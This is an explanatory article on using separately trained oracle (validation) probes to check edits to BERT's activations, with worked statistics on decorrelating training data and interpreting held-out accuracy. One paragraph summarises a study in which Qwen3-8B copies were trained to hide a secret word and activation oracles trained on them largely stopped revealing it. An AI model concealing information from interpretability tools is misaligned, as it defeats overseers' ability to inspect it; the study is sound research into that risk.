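# Oracle probes for checking edits to language-model activations, and what their held-out accuracy shows

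## What an oracle probe is and what it is used to judge

An oracle probe is a classifier that researchers train to read one concept from a language model's internal state and use as the reference for judging edits to that state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, often investigate what a model's internal state does by altering whatever seems to carry a concept, letting the model finish its computation and watching how the output changes. What they infer from that change is only as good as the edit. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposed oracle probes as a way to check the edit.

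### Activations, probes and edits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token position. That vector is an activation. In the smaller standard version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, each activation has 768 numbers. BERT learned by filling in missing words, with the marker [MASK] standing in each gap, so a sentence with a gap makes a natural test of its grammar. Canby and colleagues use this one:

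"The boy with the keys [MASK] the door."

BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock", because the subject, "boy", is singular. The plural "keys" is right beside the gap but does not affect the form of the verb. The sentence therefore contains two concepts of the same kind with opposite values. An edit should change the subject's number, which is the target concept, and leave the number of "keys", the off-target concept, unchanged.

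The 768 numbers in the activation at the gap are unlabeled, so researchers train a probe to find out whether they encode the subject as singular or plural. They first collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural (Canby and colleagues drew on a set of more than a million from Wikipedia). They then run each sentence through BERT, save the activation at the gap in a chosen layer, and fit a classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from that activation alone. Training the probe does not change BERT. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small neural network that can also pick up patterns no weighted sum captures. Both kinds of probe output a probability for each value, say 0.98 for singular and 0.02 for plural.

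Many edits start from such a probe. Take a linear one with weights *w*, and suppose that the weighted sum *w·h* is positive for activations *h* with a plural subject and negative for those with a singular one. To remove the concept, subtract the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

*h′* = *h* − (*w·h* / *w·w*) *w*

Now *w·h′* is zero, so the probe can no longer tell a singular subject from a plural one. Other directions in the vector may still hold the same information, so a concept-removal method called INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a new linear probe on what remains, subtracts the component along that probe's direction, and repeats. A counterfactual edit instead tries to make the activation encode the other value, here a plural subject. AlterRep does this by running INLP and then adding a component along the same directions, toward the plural side.

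An MLP probe has no single direction to subtract, so researchers borrow adversarial attacks, which are techniques developed to fool classifiers. They calculate whether to raise or lower each number in the activation to make the probe more confident of "plural", then shift each number that way by no more than a set limit.

The edited vector then replaces the original, and BERT's remaining layers run on it. If BERT now gives the higher probability to "lock", the natural conclusion is that it uses the subject's number to predict the verb. This kind of experiment is called causal probing.

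### Why an edit needs a separate check

If BERT switches to "lock", the edit may have made the subject plural, as intended. Or it may have strengthened the trace of the plural "keys", or damaged the vector in some other way that happens to favour the plural verb. If BERT sticks with "locks", it may not use the subject's number at that point, or the edit may have missed some of the information and later layers used what remained. We can't tell from the output alone which of these happened. Canby and colleagues cite earlier studies in which information that had supposedly been removed could still be recovered, and others in which an edit did much of its damage to correlated concepts.

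A reader can see that "boy" in a sentence is singular, but no one can directly inspect an activation to see what value the model encodes. Canby and colleagues give this as their reason for adding a further set of probes.

The editing probe, which is the probe used to make the edit, can't be used to check whether the edit worked. After the subtraction above, *w·h′* is zero whatever the original activation contained. An adversarial edit changes the activation until the editing probe outputs "plural" or the edit reaches its limit. The probe would respond the same way if the edit had exploited a quirk of that probe and left intact everything BERT uses to represent the subject.

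Canby and colleagues train oracle probes on sentences that were not used to train the editing probes, and run them on the activation before and after the edit. In the running example, a good counterfactual edit changes the prediction of the oracle probe for the subject's number from "singular" to "plural", while the oracle probe for the number of "keys" gives the same probabilities as before. They call success on the target concept completeness and success in leaving the off-target concept unchanged selectivity. They score each from 0 to 1 and combine the two into a reliability score. Neither completeness nor selectivity is very useful alone. For example, an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness.

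Training the two probes on separate data removes the circularity but does not make them independent. When Canby and colleagues replaced their MLP oracle probes with linear ones, the linear removal methods scored as somewhat more complete and less selective. This would be expected if linear probes trained on different sentences still learn similar directions.

### From "oracle probe" to "validation probe"

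In the first version of their paper, from August 2024, Canby and colleagues defined an oracle probe as one that perfectly determines what an activation encodes. They added that no such probe exists, and approximated it with a trained MLP. The term therefore covered both the ideal oracle, which makes no mistakes, and the trained oracle probe that approximates it. The trained probes in that version worked on BERT's final layer. They got the subject's grammatical number right in 99.4% of test sentences and the number of the noun before the gap right in 88.4%.

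Those percentages compare the probe's output with the grammar of the sentences. They do not measure how far a trained probe is from the ideal one, because that would require comparing its output with a perfect reading of what the activation contains, which nobody has.

In the revised version of February 2025, Canby and colleagues renamed the oracle probe a "validation probe" and defined it more modestly, as a probe that is trained independently of the editing probes and returns a probability for each value of the concept. They *interpret* this probability as the degree to which the activation encodes a belief by the model that the input has that value. The paper was published with the new term in December 2025, as Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, in the proceedings of a computational-linguistics conference in Mumbai.

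"Oracle" suggests that the probe's reading is the truth about the activation, give or take some error. "Validation probe" describes only what the probe is used for, and an ordinary, fallible classifier can be used that way. Under the new name, the researchers are making an interpretation when they take the classifier's output to show what the activation contains, and they could be wrong. A reader can therefore conclude less from the reliability scores, though the scores themselves hardly changed. For the final layer, the best scores of all six editing methods are the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions to four decimal places, with AlterRep at 0.8346 in both.

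A validation probe is still expected to give singular and plural 50% each when an activation holds no information about the subject's number. An ordinary classifier with no evidence does better to use the base rate, and about 70% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular. Canby and colleagues note this difference and argue that a validation probe has to report which value the activation favours, and that an activation stripped of the concept favours neither. This reasoning is sound for an ideal oracle, but the actual probes were trained by ordinary classification on data that kept the natural mix of singular and plural, and nothing in that training pushes them towards an even split.

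### Three questions about one concept

Probing experiments involve three questions that are easy to confuse. Does the sentence have a singular subject? Does the activation at the gap encode that the subject is singular? Does BERT use that information when it picks the verb?

The training labels describe only the sentence. Researchers take them from its grammar and train the probe to match them, then treat the probe's output as information about the activation. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) state the strong form of the assumption behind this step: a model represents a property if and only if a classifier can consistently predict the property from the model's activations. This assumption can fail in at least two ways.

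BERT may encode the subject of a long, tangled sentence as plural when it is grammatically singular. The ideal oracle would then output "plural", and Canby and colleagues say explicitly that a validation probe should too, because its task is to decode what the model represents, right or wrong. But the label for that sentence is "singular", so training pushes the probe away from the correct reading of the activation, and an accuracy test counts that reading as a mistake. A perfect accuracy score would therefore be slightly suspicious, since it would mean either that BERT never makes this error or that the probe sometimes reaches the grammatical answer without relying on BERT's encoding of the subject's number.

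A probe may also score well by learning the task itself, even if the activations don't encode the linguistic property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model older than BERT, and parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags at random. ELMo could not have learned these invented tags, but an MLP probe still got 92.8% of them right, against 97.3% for the real parts of speech. It could do this because the activations reveal which word stands at each position, and the probe had memorised a tag for each word. The same could happen with the boy and his keys. If the activation at the gap revealed that the subject was the word "boy", a probe could supply "singular" from memory, whether or not BERT had computed the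 subject's number at that point.

Even when a probe reads a property correctly from an activation, the model may not use that property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove several grammatical properties from BERT's final layer and measured how well BERT could still predict words. A linear probe had identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information did not hurt BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse parts of speech, which a probe could read with 92% accuracy, lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. In these runs BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the words were masked, as in the example with the boy, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across the six properties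 studied, the paper found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

This is good evidence that a model can hold information it does not use, at least at that point in the computation. But the argument depends on the edit having worked. Elazar and colleagues ran INLP until a linear probe scored no more than about one point above guessing. Phrase boundaries could still have survived in a form that a linear probe misses, and a separately trained MLP probe could have tested for this. In this kind of experiment, an oracle probe helps judge whether the activation still encodes the concept, and so whether the edit worked. Evidence about whether the model uses the concept has to come from the model's output.

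### Similar names for other things

"Selectivity" has a second meaning in this literature. Hewitt and Liang use it for a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their MLP had a selectivity of 4.5 points (97.3 minus 92.8). A linear probe had 26.0 points (97.2 minus 71.2), because it was almost as accurate on the real parts of speech but much worse at memorising random tags. Canby and colleagues use the word for how little an edit disturbs the off-target concepts. They take this sense from Elazar and colleagues, who had already warned in a footnote against confusing the two. Elazar and colleagues tested an edit's selectivity without an oracle probe, by giving the removed label back to the model, retraining the last step and checking whether word prediction recovered. A probe's high selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense does not show whether an edit leaves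 off-target concepts intact.

"Activation oracles" also differ from oracle probes. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, describe them as language models trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations. An activation oracle can take any question and reply in words, whereas an oracle probe returns probabilities over a fixed list of values for one concept. This makes the activation oracle far more flexible but also gives it more ways to go wrong. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. In the setting with the clearest effect, an activation oracle trained on the unmodified model named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on activations from a model with that same secret word named it in only 35%, although linear probes could still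 decode the word from inside the oracle.

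## Choosing the concepts, the training data and the type of probe

The research question determines the target concept, so researchers who want to know whether BERT uses the subject's number will edit the subject's number. But they have to choose the off-target concepts, and even a high selectivity score covers only the ones they choose. An edit that leaves the number of "keys" unchanged might still change the tense of the sentence or remove the information that "boy" refers to a person, and researchers will notice only if they have trained an oracle probe for the affected concept.

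### Which off-target concepts to list

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (the paper's original title), wanted a task in which a single two-valued concept determines the right answer, while a second concept has no grammatical bearing on the answer but may be correlated with it. They listed just one such task, subject-verb agreement. Its second concept is the number of the noun directly before the gap, if that noun is the object of a preposition, as "keys" is in "with the keys". About 83% of their sentences have no such noun, so all the evidence about selectivity comes from the other 17%. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same framework to two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and used the same pair of concepts for subject-verb agreement.

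The list has only one concept, but it is well chosen. An edit is most likely to damage concepts of the same kind as the target, because a model may encode them in similar ways. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained linear probes on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using restaurant reviews labelled separately for the writer's opinion of the service and of the food. The direction in the activations that separated good from bad service overlapped heavily with the one that separated good from bad food, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). An edit along the service direction would therefore also shift the food opinion. The directions for the grammatical number of "boy" and of "keys" could easily overlap in the same way.

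A concept with no natural connection to the target can also affect a probe if the two are correlated in the training sample. In the Amazon product reviews that Klein used, writers refer to themselves about equally often in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64% against 30%). Klein built training sets in which each of these features matched negative sentiment 90% of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then typically moved the probes' sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the distance between the two classes, compared with 5% to 6% for negation. Researchers therefore need to look for correlations in the sample they train on, because intuition about which concepts go together in the language would have missed first-person reference, the feature with the larger effect.

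Some concepts don't belong on the list because a good edit ought to change them. If an edit makes the subject plural, the verb form the model predicts should become plural too, and counting this as damage would penalise the edit for working. Other cases are harder to decide. Klein tried to change negation without changing sentiment, for instance by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Two language models that reread the accepted rewrites judged 12% to 22% of them to be broken or to have changed the opinion, its strength or a fact. If people can barely change one concept in a sentence without changing the other, it's unclear what a selective edit to the activation would be.

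A long list of off-target concepts can also make an edit look more selective than it is, because Canby and colleagues average selectivity over all of them. Suppose an edit scores 0.4 on the only off-target concept, the grammatical number of the other noun. Adding four concepts that the edit could hardly have affected, each with a score of 1, raises the average to 0.88. The individual scores should appear next to the average.

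### Separate sentences for the two sets of probes

Canby and colleagues used 40% of their sentences to train oracle probes, 40% to train editing probes and 20% to test the edits. They set aside 5% of each training portion for choosing among versions of a probe. The test portion has about 305,000 sentences, so each training portion has roughly 610,000.

Training the oracle probe and the editing probe on separate sentences keeps the oracle probe from learning the same chance patterns as the editing probe. Otherwise, an edit that relied only on those patterns could pass the oracle probe's check.

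Splitting the data does not remove biases shared by the whole collection. Both training portions are Wikipedia prose labelled from the same syntax annotations, so a construction that is annotated wrongly is wrong in both. Canby and colleagues also kept only sentences in which BERT's vocabulary contains both forms of the verb, which presumably favours common verbs. Two probes trained on different portions can therefore learn the same mistake, and their agreement would not be evidence against it.

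The same words also appear in both halves, and Hewitt and Liang's control task showed that a probe can memorise the labels of words in its training data. An oracle probe and an editing probe trained on entirely different sentences could therefore both have memorised the label "singular" for "boy".

A stricter split would put every sentence with "boy" or "boys" as its subject into the same portion, and do the same for every other noun. An oracle probe would then have to check edits to sentences whose subject nouns it wasn't trained on. Klein took a similar precaution with the restaurant reviews, keeping each original review in the same portion as its rewritten versions. Training the oracle probes on another source, such as fiction or news, would also remove some of the biases specific to Wikipedia. The probes might then do worse on the Wikipedia test sentences, so researchers would have to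 decide how much accuracy to give up for the extra independence.

Some edits need no editing probe. Khorasani and colleagues compute their edits from the language model's output, changing the activation so that "run" becomes more probable and "runs" less so. The oracle probe then has no editing probe to share accidental quirks with, but it can still be biased.

### Making the concepts independent

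If plural subjects tend to appear with other plural nouns in the training data, a probe for the subject's number can gain accuracy by also using the other noun's number. In an extreme case from Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, a probe's accuracy rose with the correlation between its concept and another feature, even though the activations did not contain the concept.

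Canby and colleagues therefore dropped sentences from the oracle probes' training data until the subject's number and the other noun's number were statistically independent, while keeping the overall shares of singular and plural for each. They did not print the resulting counts. They did print a table for the test set, which can serve as an illustration of the method. For sentences that contain both nouns, the counts in thousands are:

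| | Other noun singular | Other noun plural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject singular | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Subject plural | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

The other noun is plural in 29% of the sentences with a plural subject, but in only 14% of those with a singular one. The correlation coefficient for a two-by-two table is

(31 × 4 − 5 × 10) / √(36 × 14 × 41 × 9) ≈ 0.17

where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

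Under independence, the share of each cell equals the product of its row share and its column share. Singular subjects make up 72% of these sentences and plural other nouns 18%, so sentences like the one about the boy and his keys should make up 72% × 18%, or 12.96%. The actual share is 10%. Subsampling can only take sentences away, so the total has to shrink until the 5,000 sentences in this cell amount to 12.96% of it:

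5,000 / 0.1296 ≈ 38,600

The other three cells have more than enough sentences at that size. The largest independent subset with the original label shares therefore keeps about 38,600 of the 50,000 sentences: 22,800 with both nouns singular, 8,900 with only the subject plural, 1,900 with both plural, and all 5,000 with a singular subject and a plural other noun. The printed counts are rounded to the nearest thousand, so the true figure could differ by a few thousand. If the training portion has the same mix, it would yield about twice as many sentences, which is plenty for a small classifier.

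Taking 4,000 sentences from every cell would also make the concepts independent. This would leave only 16,000 sentences, but singular and plural would be equally common, so the probe couldn't exceed 50% accuracy by always predicting the same one.

Weighting avoids discarding data. Each sentence's training weight is the share of the data its cell should have divided by the share it does have. In this table, a sentence with a singular subject and a plural other noun would have a weight of 1.30, and one with two plurals a weight of 0.63.

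Klein's results suggest that decorrelating the training data largely stops a probe for one concept from responding to changes in another. When opinions of food and service matched in 90% of the training reviews, rewriting only the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. These figures are for probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically tied with the most accurate one. With decorrelated training data, the score moved by 2% to 28% for probes of nearly the best accuracy. In the other three pairs of concepts Klein tested this way, it moved by no more than 8% in either direction. Klein's correlated data had a correlation coefficient of 0.8, though, so there was much more to correct than in the table above.

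Part of the problem remained on the restaurant reviews. The typical net movement was 7%, but the typical movement for an individual review was 25%, because increases in some reviews cancelled decreases in others. Klein attributes part of what remained to the overlap between the food and service directions in the activations. This overlap is in the language model itself, so choosing different training sentences can't remove it. Klein tested only linear probes, so it's unknown how well an MLP probe would handle the overlap.

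The agreement test set also has 254,000 sentences with no prepositional object before the gap. In many of them the nearest noun is presumably the subject itself, as in "The boy [MASK] the door". If this were true of all of them, adding them to the 38,600 decorrelated sentences would make the nearest noun's number match the subject's in about 95% of the training data. The probe could then easily learn the nearest noun's number instead of the subject's. To avoid this, a researcher could train the subject's probe only on sentences with two nouns, or give those sentences much more weight.

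Each additional off-target concept makes balancing harder. If every concept has two values, a target and one off-target concept give four cells, but a target and five off-target concepts give 64. A dataset of 50,000 sentences would then average fewer than 800 per cell, and in a balanced sample no cell can be larger than the rarest one. A researcher can instead balance the target against one off-target concept at a time, but the probe may still rely on any of the others.

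### Why the editing probes kept the correlation

Canby and colleagues decorrelated only the oracle probes' data. They left the correlation in the editing probes' data because they wanted to see how it affects an edit, and because researchers who edit activations in practice can't always control for it.

If the editing probe has learned a mixture of the subject's number and the other noun's, an edit based on it will shift both. An oracle probe for the other noun, trained on decorrelated data, should detect that shift as a loss of selectivity. If the oracle probes had learned the same mixture, the one for the subject would respond to a change in "keys" as if "boy" had changed, and the edit would look more complete than it was. The one for "keys" would respond to a change in "boy", so even an edit that changed only the subject's number would look unselective.

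The drawback of this arrangement is that a low selectivity score has two possible causes. The editing method may be imprecise, or it may have accurately followed a probe that learned from correlated data. Repeating the edit with an editing probe trained on decorrelated sentences would separate the two, since this should reduce only the problem caused by correlated data.

### When a combination hardly ever occurs

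The smallest cells in the agreement table have thousands of sentences, but natural data is often more lopsided. In the biographies that Klein used, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. If the agreement table had only 50 sentences with a singular subject and a plural other noun, the largest independent subset would shrink to about 800 sentences out of 45,000. Weighting would keep the other sentences, but each of the 50 would count about 56 times, and the probe would learn whatever peculiarities those 50 had.

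Writing the missing sentences is usually better. This is almost mechanical for grammatical number, since changing "key" to "keys" in "The boy with the key" produces the missing combination. Other concepts need more care. Klein had a language model rewrite texts to change only the nuisance, then had two language models judge the results. Both judges accepted 93% of the rewrites that changed a person's gender in a biography, but only 58% of those that added or removed a negation. Klein used the rewrites to test probes, not to train them, but training data would need similar screening. It would also help to include some rewritten sentences in every cell, because otherwise the probe could learn to use signs of machine editing as a clue.

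Another option is to remove the nuisance from the activations before training the probe. Klein estimated the average difference between activations with and without the nuisance, holding the target fixed, and subtracted the component along that direction. This needs only enough examples to get a usable average. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the effect of a gender change on the occupation score from 22% to 7% of the distance between surgeons and nurses, with equivalent accuracy. However, an oracle probe built this way can't respond to anything an edit does along the removed direction, so it will miss part of the intended change if the target also lies partly along that direction.

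If researchers cannot find or write examples of a combination, they cannot train a probe to distinguish the two concepts. They should then drop the off-target concept and report that the edit's effect on it is unknown.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Once the data is ready, there is still the classifier to choose. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a probe should be simple or powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the case for power by treating probing as a measurement of mutual information, which is how much an activation *R* reduces uncertainty about a concept *T*:

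*I(T; R)* = *H(T)* − *H(T | R)*

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the concept before the activation is known, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term depends on the true probabilities of the concept's values given the activation, which are unknown. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) uses the same formulation and calls the mutual information intractable for this reason.

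A trained probe *q* provides a limit. Its cross-entropy, *H_q*, is a penalty for giving low probability to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. It equals *H(T | R)* plus a term for how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. That extra term can't be negative, so

*I(T; R)* ≥ *H(T)* − *H_q(T | R)*

Apart from sampling error, no probe overestimates the information an activation holds about a concept, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated 3.61 bits of uncertainty before reading BERT's activation and 0.23 bits after. The activation therefore holds at least 3.38 bits about the part of speech. A weaker probe would have left more uncertainty and given a lower estimate.

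Their own results show that even strong probes can underestimate how much information an activation contains. In theory, BERT's activation for a word in context contains at least as much information about the word's part of speech as a fixed vector for that word does. But in six of the eleven languages they studied, their estimate of this information was lower for BERT than for the fixed vectors. They attribute this to the difficulty of approximating the true probabilities with limited training data.

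### The case for a limited probe

Hewitt and Liang were worried that a powerful probe can learn the task itself, so they used their control tasks to look for probes that memorise less. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real parts of speech fell by only 0.1 points, to 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the large MLP's accuracy on the random tags rose slightly, to 93.4%.

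Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of linear and MLP probes. The MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in *-s* as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probe did this much less often. They suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of plurality and of being a proper noun. A probe for grammatical number could make the same mistake, labelling a noun plural because of traces of an *-s* when the language model encodes it as singular.

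Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between finding linguistic structure in an activation and learning the task, because the two are equivalent when the question is how much information the activation contains. They also object to the control task, because its ideal solution is a lookup table that stores one tag per word. A probe that does badly on it is just bad at memorising, and they see no reason to prefer such probes when knowing a language involves so much memory. As for the misread proper nouns, they reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall.

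*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so researchers can't treat it as a pure measure of the probe's flexibility.

Control tasks are still standard, but high selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense doesn't show that a probe follows the intended concept. A probe that reads the number of "keys" instead of the number of "boy" could do well on real data where the two are correlated and very badly on random tags, which would give it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the activation genuinely encodes the property.

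### Which argument applies to an oracle probe

Canby and colleagues sided with Pimentel and colleagues and chose more expressive probes, because an oracle probe measures the effect of an edit, not how well BERT encodes a concept to begin with. This is a reasonable choice for concept removal, since a weak probe may miss information that the edit leaves behind. If a separately trained MLP can still predict the subject's number after the edit, the removal has failed. But an oracle probe that outputs 50% for each value doesn't prove that the removal worked. Each probe gives only a lower limit on the information present, so the probe may have failed to find what remains.

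The argument works less well for counterfactual edits. Take a linear probe with weights *w* and flip the activation to the other side of its boundary:

*h′* = *h* − 2 (*w·h* / *w·w*) *w*

Now *w·h′* = −*w·h*, so the probe predicts "plural" where it predicted "singular" before. Applying the same formula again restores the original activation, so the edit destroys no information, and a new probe trained on flipped activations could recover the original number as well as before. But BERT's later layers haven't been trained on flipped activations, and if they get number from the component along *w*, they will now treat the subject as plural. Mutual information is the wrong measure here because the flip leaves it unchanged. The oracle probe has to get the same number from the edited activation as BERT's later layers would, and high accuracy on unedited activations does not guarantee that.

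Hewitt and Liang's worry applies to this second job. An edit might change everything BERT uses to represent the subject's number but leave the word's identity intact. An MLP oracle probe that had memorised "singular" for "boy" could then still predict "singular", and the edit would look incomplete. Similarly, a probe that had memorised "plural" for "keys" would hide damage to the off-target concept and make the edit look more selective than it was.

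Pimentel and colleagues prove that this problem is worse for very powerful probes. If every sentence produces different activations, then the activations for the whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Researchers using a perfect probe would therefore learn about the language but nothing about how the model represents it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should study how *easily* a probe can extract information, but they don't offer a measure of this.

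An oracle probe should therefore be just strong enough to catch what a linear probe misses. A researcher could start with a small hidden layer and enlarge it only while performance on held-out sentences clearly improves. To check the result, the researcher could adapt a control task by giving every subject noun a random label, "singular" or "plural", and training the same kind of probe to predict that label from the activation at the gap. The probe would then be tested on new sentences containing the same nouns. If it scores well above 50%, the activation contains enough information about the noun for the probe to memorize each noun's label, and the split by noun described above would be worth the extra work.

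### What Canby and colleagues chose, and how much it mattered

For each concept, Canby and colleagues tried 36 combinations of MLP size and learning rate, using one, two or three hidden layers, each with 64, 256, 512 or 1,024 units, and three learning rates. They kept the MLP with the highest accuracy on the validation sentences, which they had decorrelated in the same way as the training sentences. Even the narrowest layers had more than six times the 10 units that were enough for Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task. The two tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the MLPs were too large, but they didn't test whether a much smaller one would work.

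They also selected probes by accuracy, although the argument they rely on supports choosing the one with the lowest cross-entropy. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) explains that the tightest estimate of the information comes from the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and chose among them by that measure. Accuracy counts a correct answer given 51% probability the same as one given 99%, but the scores for an edit are computed from those probabilities.

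The MLP oracle probes were more accurate than linear ones at every layer of BERT, but when Canby and colleagues repeated their comparison with linear oracle probes, the editing methods ranked in the same order of reliability at each layer as with the MLP probes. The scores for adversarial edits barely changed. AlterRep, which edits along linear directions, scored lower on selectivity, so its lead over the adversarial edits in the last layers was smaller. Canby and colleagues expected this, because a linear edit moves the activation along directions that a linear probe uses, while an MLP can also use information that the edit leaves in nonlinear form.

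So their ranking of methods does not depend on the type of probe, but the selectivity score of a linear edit partly does. It makes sense to report results for both linear and MLP probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for probes in general, using small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. In one set of its models, an MLP probe on a transformer's layer-2 activations reached 96.9% accuracy and a linear probe reached 96.1%. In another set, the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe, so the linear probe's poor result there was not due to its simplicity.

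Agreement between a linear and an MLP oracle probe is limited evidence. Canby and colleagues trained both on the same sentences with the same labels, so a correlated concept that nobody listed could cause the same errors in both.

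## What held-out accuracy shows about a probe and what it leaves open

Researchers usually judge a trained probe first by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Canby and colleagues' oracle probes scored 99.4% for the subject's grammatical number and 88.4% for the other noun's.

High held-out accuracy shows that this kind of probe can predict these labels from these activations on similar text. A probe that had only memorized its training sentences would fail on new ones, so the activations must contain something that varies with the subject's number. This could be the number itself or anything that correlates with it in Wikipedia.

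Low accuracy is easier to interpret. If a probe does no better than chance on ordinary sentences, researchers can't use it to check an edit. The activation may lack the information, or the probe may be unable to extract it. Either way, researchers need to try a different probe or drop the concept.

### Comparing accuracy with the base rate

About 69.8% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular. A "probe" that ignored the activation and always answered "singular" would therefore be right 69.8% of the time. For the other noun, the same answer would be right 81.5% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of this baseline's errors that the probe removes:

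(accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

For the subject's number, this gives

(0.994 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698) ≈ 0.98

and for the other noun's number

(0.884 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.37

These two results are calculated from the printed figures; Canby and colleagues do not report them. The probe for the subject removes nearly all of the baseline's errors, while the probe for the other noun removes little more than a third. The difference looks much smaller in the raw percentages, which are 11 points apart.

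The calculation only makes sense if the accuracy and the base rate come from the same examples. The 81.5% is the share of singular nouns among the roughly 50,000 test sentences that have a second noun, so it is the right baseline for the 88.4%. The 69.8% covers all 305,000 sentences, so a test of the subject's probe on only the sentences with two nouns would need 72% as its baseline instead.

With 50,000 test sentences, the sampling error on 88.4% is about 0.15 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the weak result. BERT doesn't need the other noun's number to choose the verb, so its final layer may keep little of that information at the gap. Whatever the reason, the experiment's only check on the off-target concept is a rather poor one.

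The editing probes did slightly better on the same test, with 99.5% and 90.8%. For the other noun, the editing probe made about half as many errors as the baseline. Canby and colleagues trained it on data that kept the correlation between the two nouns. In the test set, a plural subject multiplies the odds that the other noun is plural by about 2.5, so a probe can use the subject to improve its prediction when the evidence about the other noun is weak. This raises its accuracy but makes it worse for checking edits, so comparing the probes on accuracy alone can be misleading. It's unclear how much of the 2.4-point difference between the editing and oracle probes comes from this, because decorrelation also left the oracle probe with fewer training sentences.

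### What accuracy guarantees on conflict cases

Overall accuracy does place some limit on how badly a nuisance can mislead a probe. Suppose that the concept and the nuisance each have two values, and that the nuisance points to the right answer in a share *r* of the test examples. The rest are conflict cases. If the probe has accuracy *g* where the two agree and *c* on the conflict cases, its overall accuracy *a* is

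*a* = *r* *g* + (1 − *r*) *c*

The most favourable assumption about the agreeing cases is that the probe gets all of them right, so that *g* = 1. All its errors are then conflict cases, which gives the lowest possible value of *c*:

*c* ≥ (*a* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The table shows this guaranteed accuracy on conflict cases for several values of *a* and *r*, with 0% wherever the formula gives a negative number.

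| Overall accuracy | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | 94% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 80% |

Suppose the nuisance agrees with the concept in 90% of held-out cases. A probe with 97% accuracy must then be right in at least 70% of the cases where the two conflict, even if all its errors fall there. A probe with 90% accuracy could be wrong in every conflict case, as it would be if it detected only the nuisance. It could also be right in every conflict case and wrong in one in nine of the cases where the nuisance and the concept agree.

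This is the same formula as the base-rate comparison, with *r* in place of the base rate. The rule "always answer singular" agrees with the label for 81.5% of the other nouns, and its conflict cases are the plurals. So 37% is also the lowest accuracy that the probe for the other noun could have on plurals such as "keys". The true figure is probably higher, but we can't rule out from the overall accuracy that the probe misreads most of them.

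The guarantee for the subject's probe is stronger. If the 99.4% covers the whole test set, the probe made about 1,800 mistakes. The subject and the other noun differ in number in about 15,000 test sentences. Even if all the mistakes were in those sentences, the probe would be right on 88% of them. On the 5,000 sentences with a singular subject and a plural other noun, like the one about the boy and his keys, its accuracy would be at least 63%. These limits are much lower than 99.4% because most test sentences have no second noun before the gap that could cause a mistake.

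High accuracy can also rule out some explanations. A probe that reads only a nuisance has accuracy *r*, so a nuisance can account for the whole result only if *r* is at least as high as *a*. A probe that reported the number of the noun nearest the gap would be wrong in those 15,000 sentences, so its accuracy would be at most about 95%. The subject's probe is more accurate than that, so it must use other information, though it could still give the nearest noun some weight.

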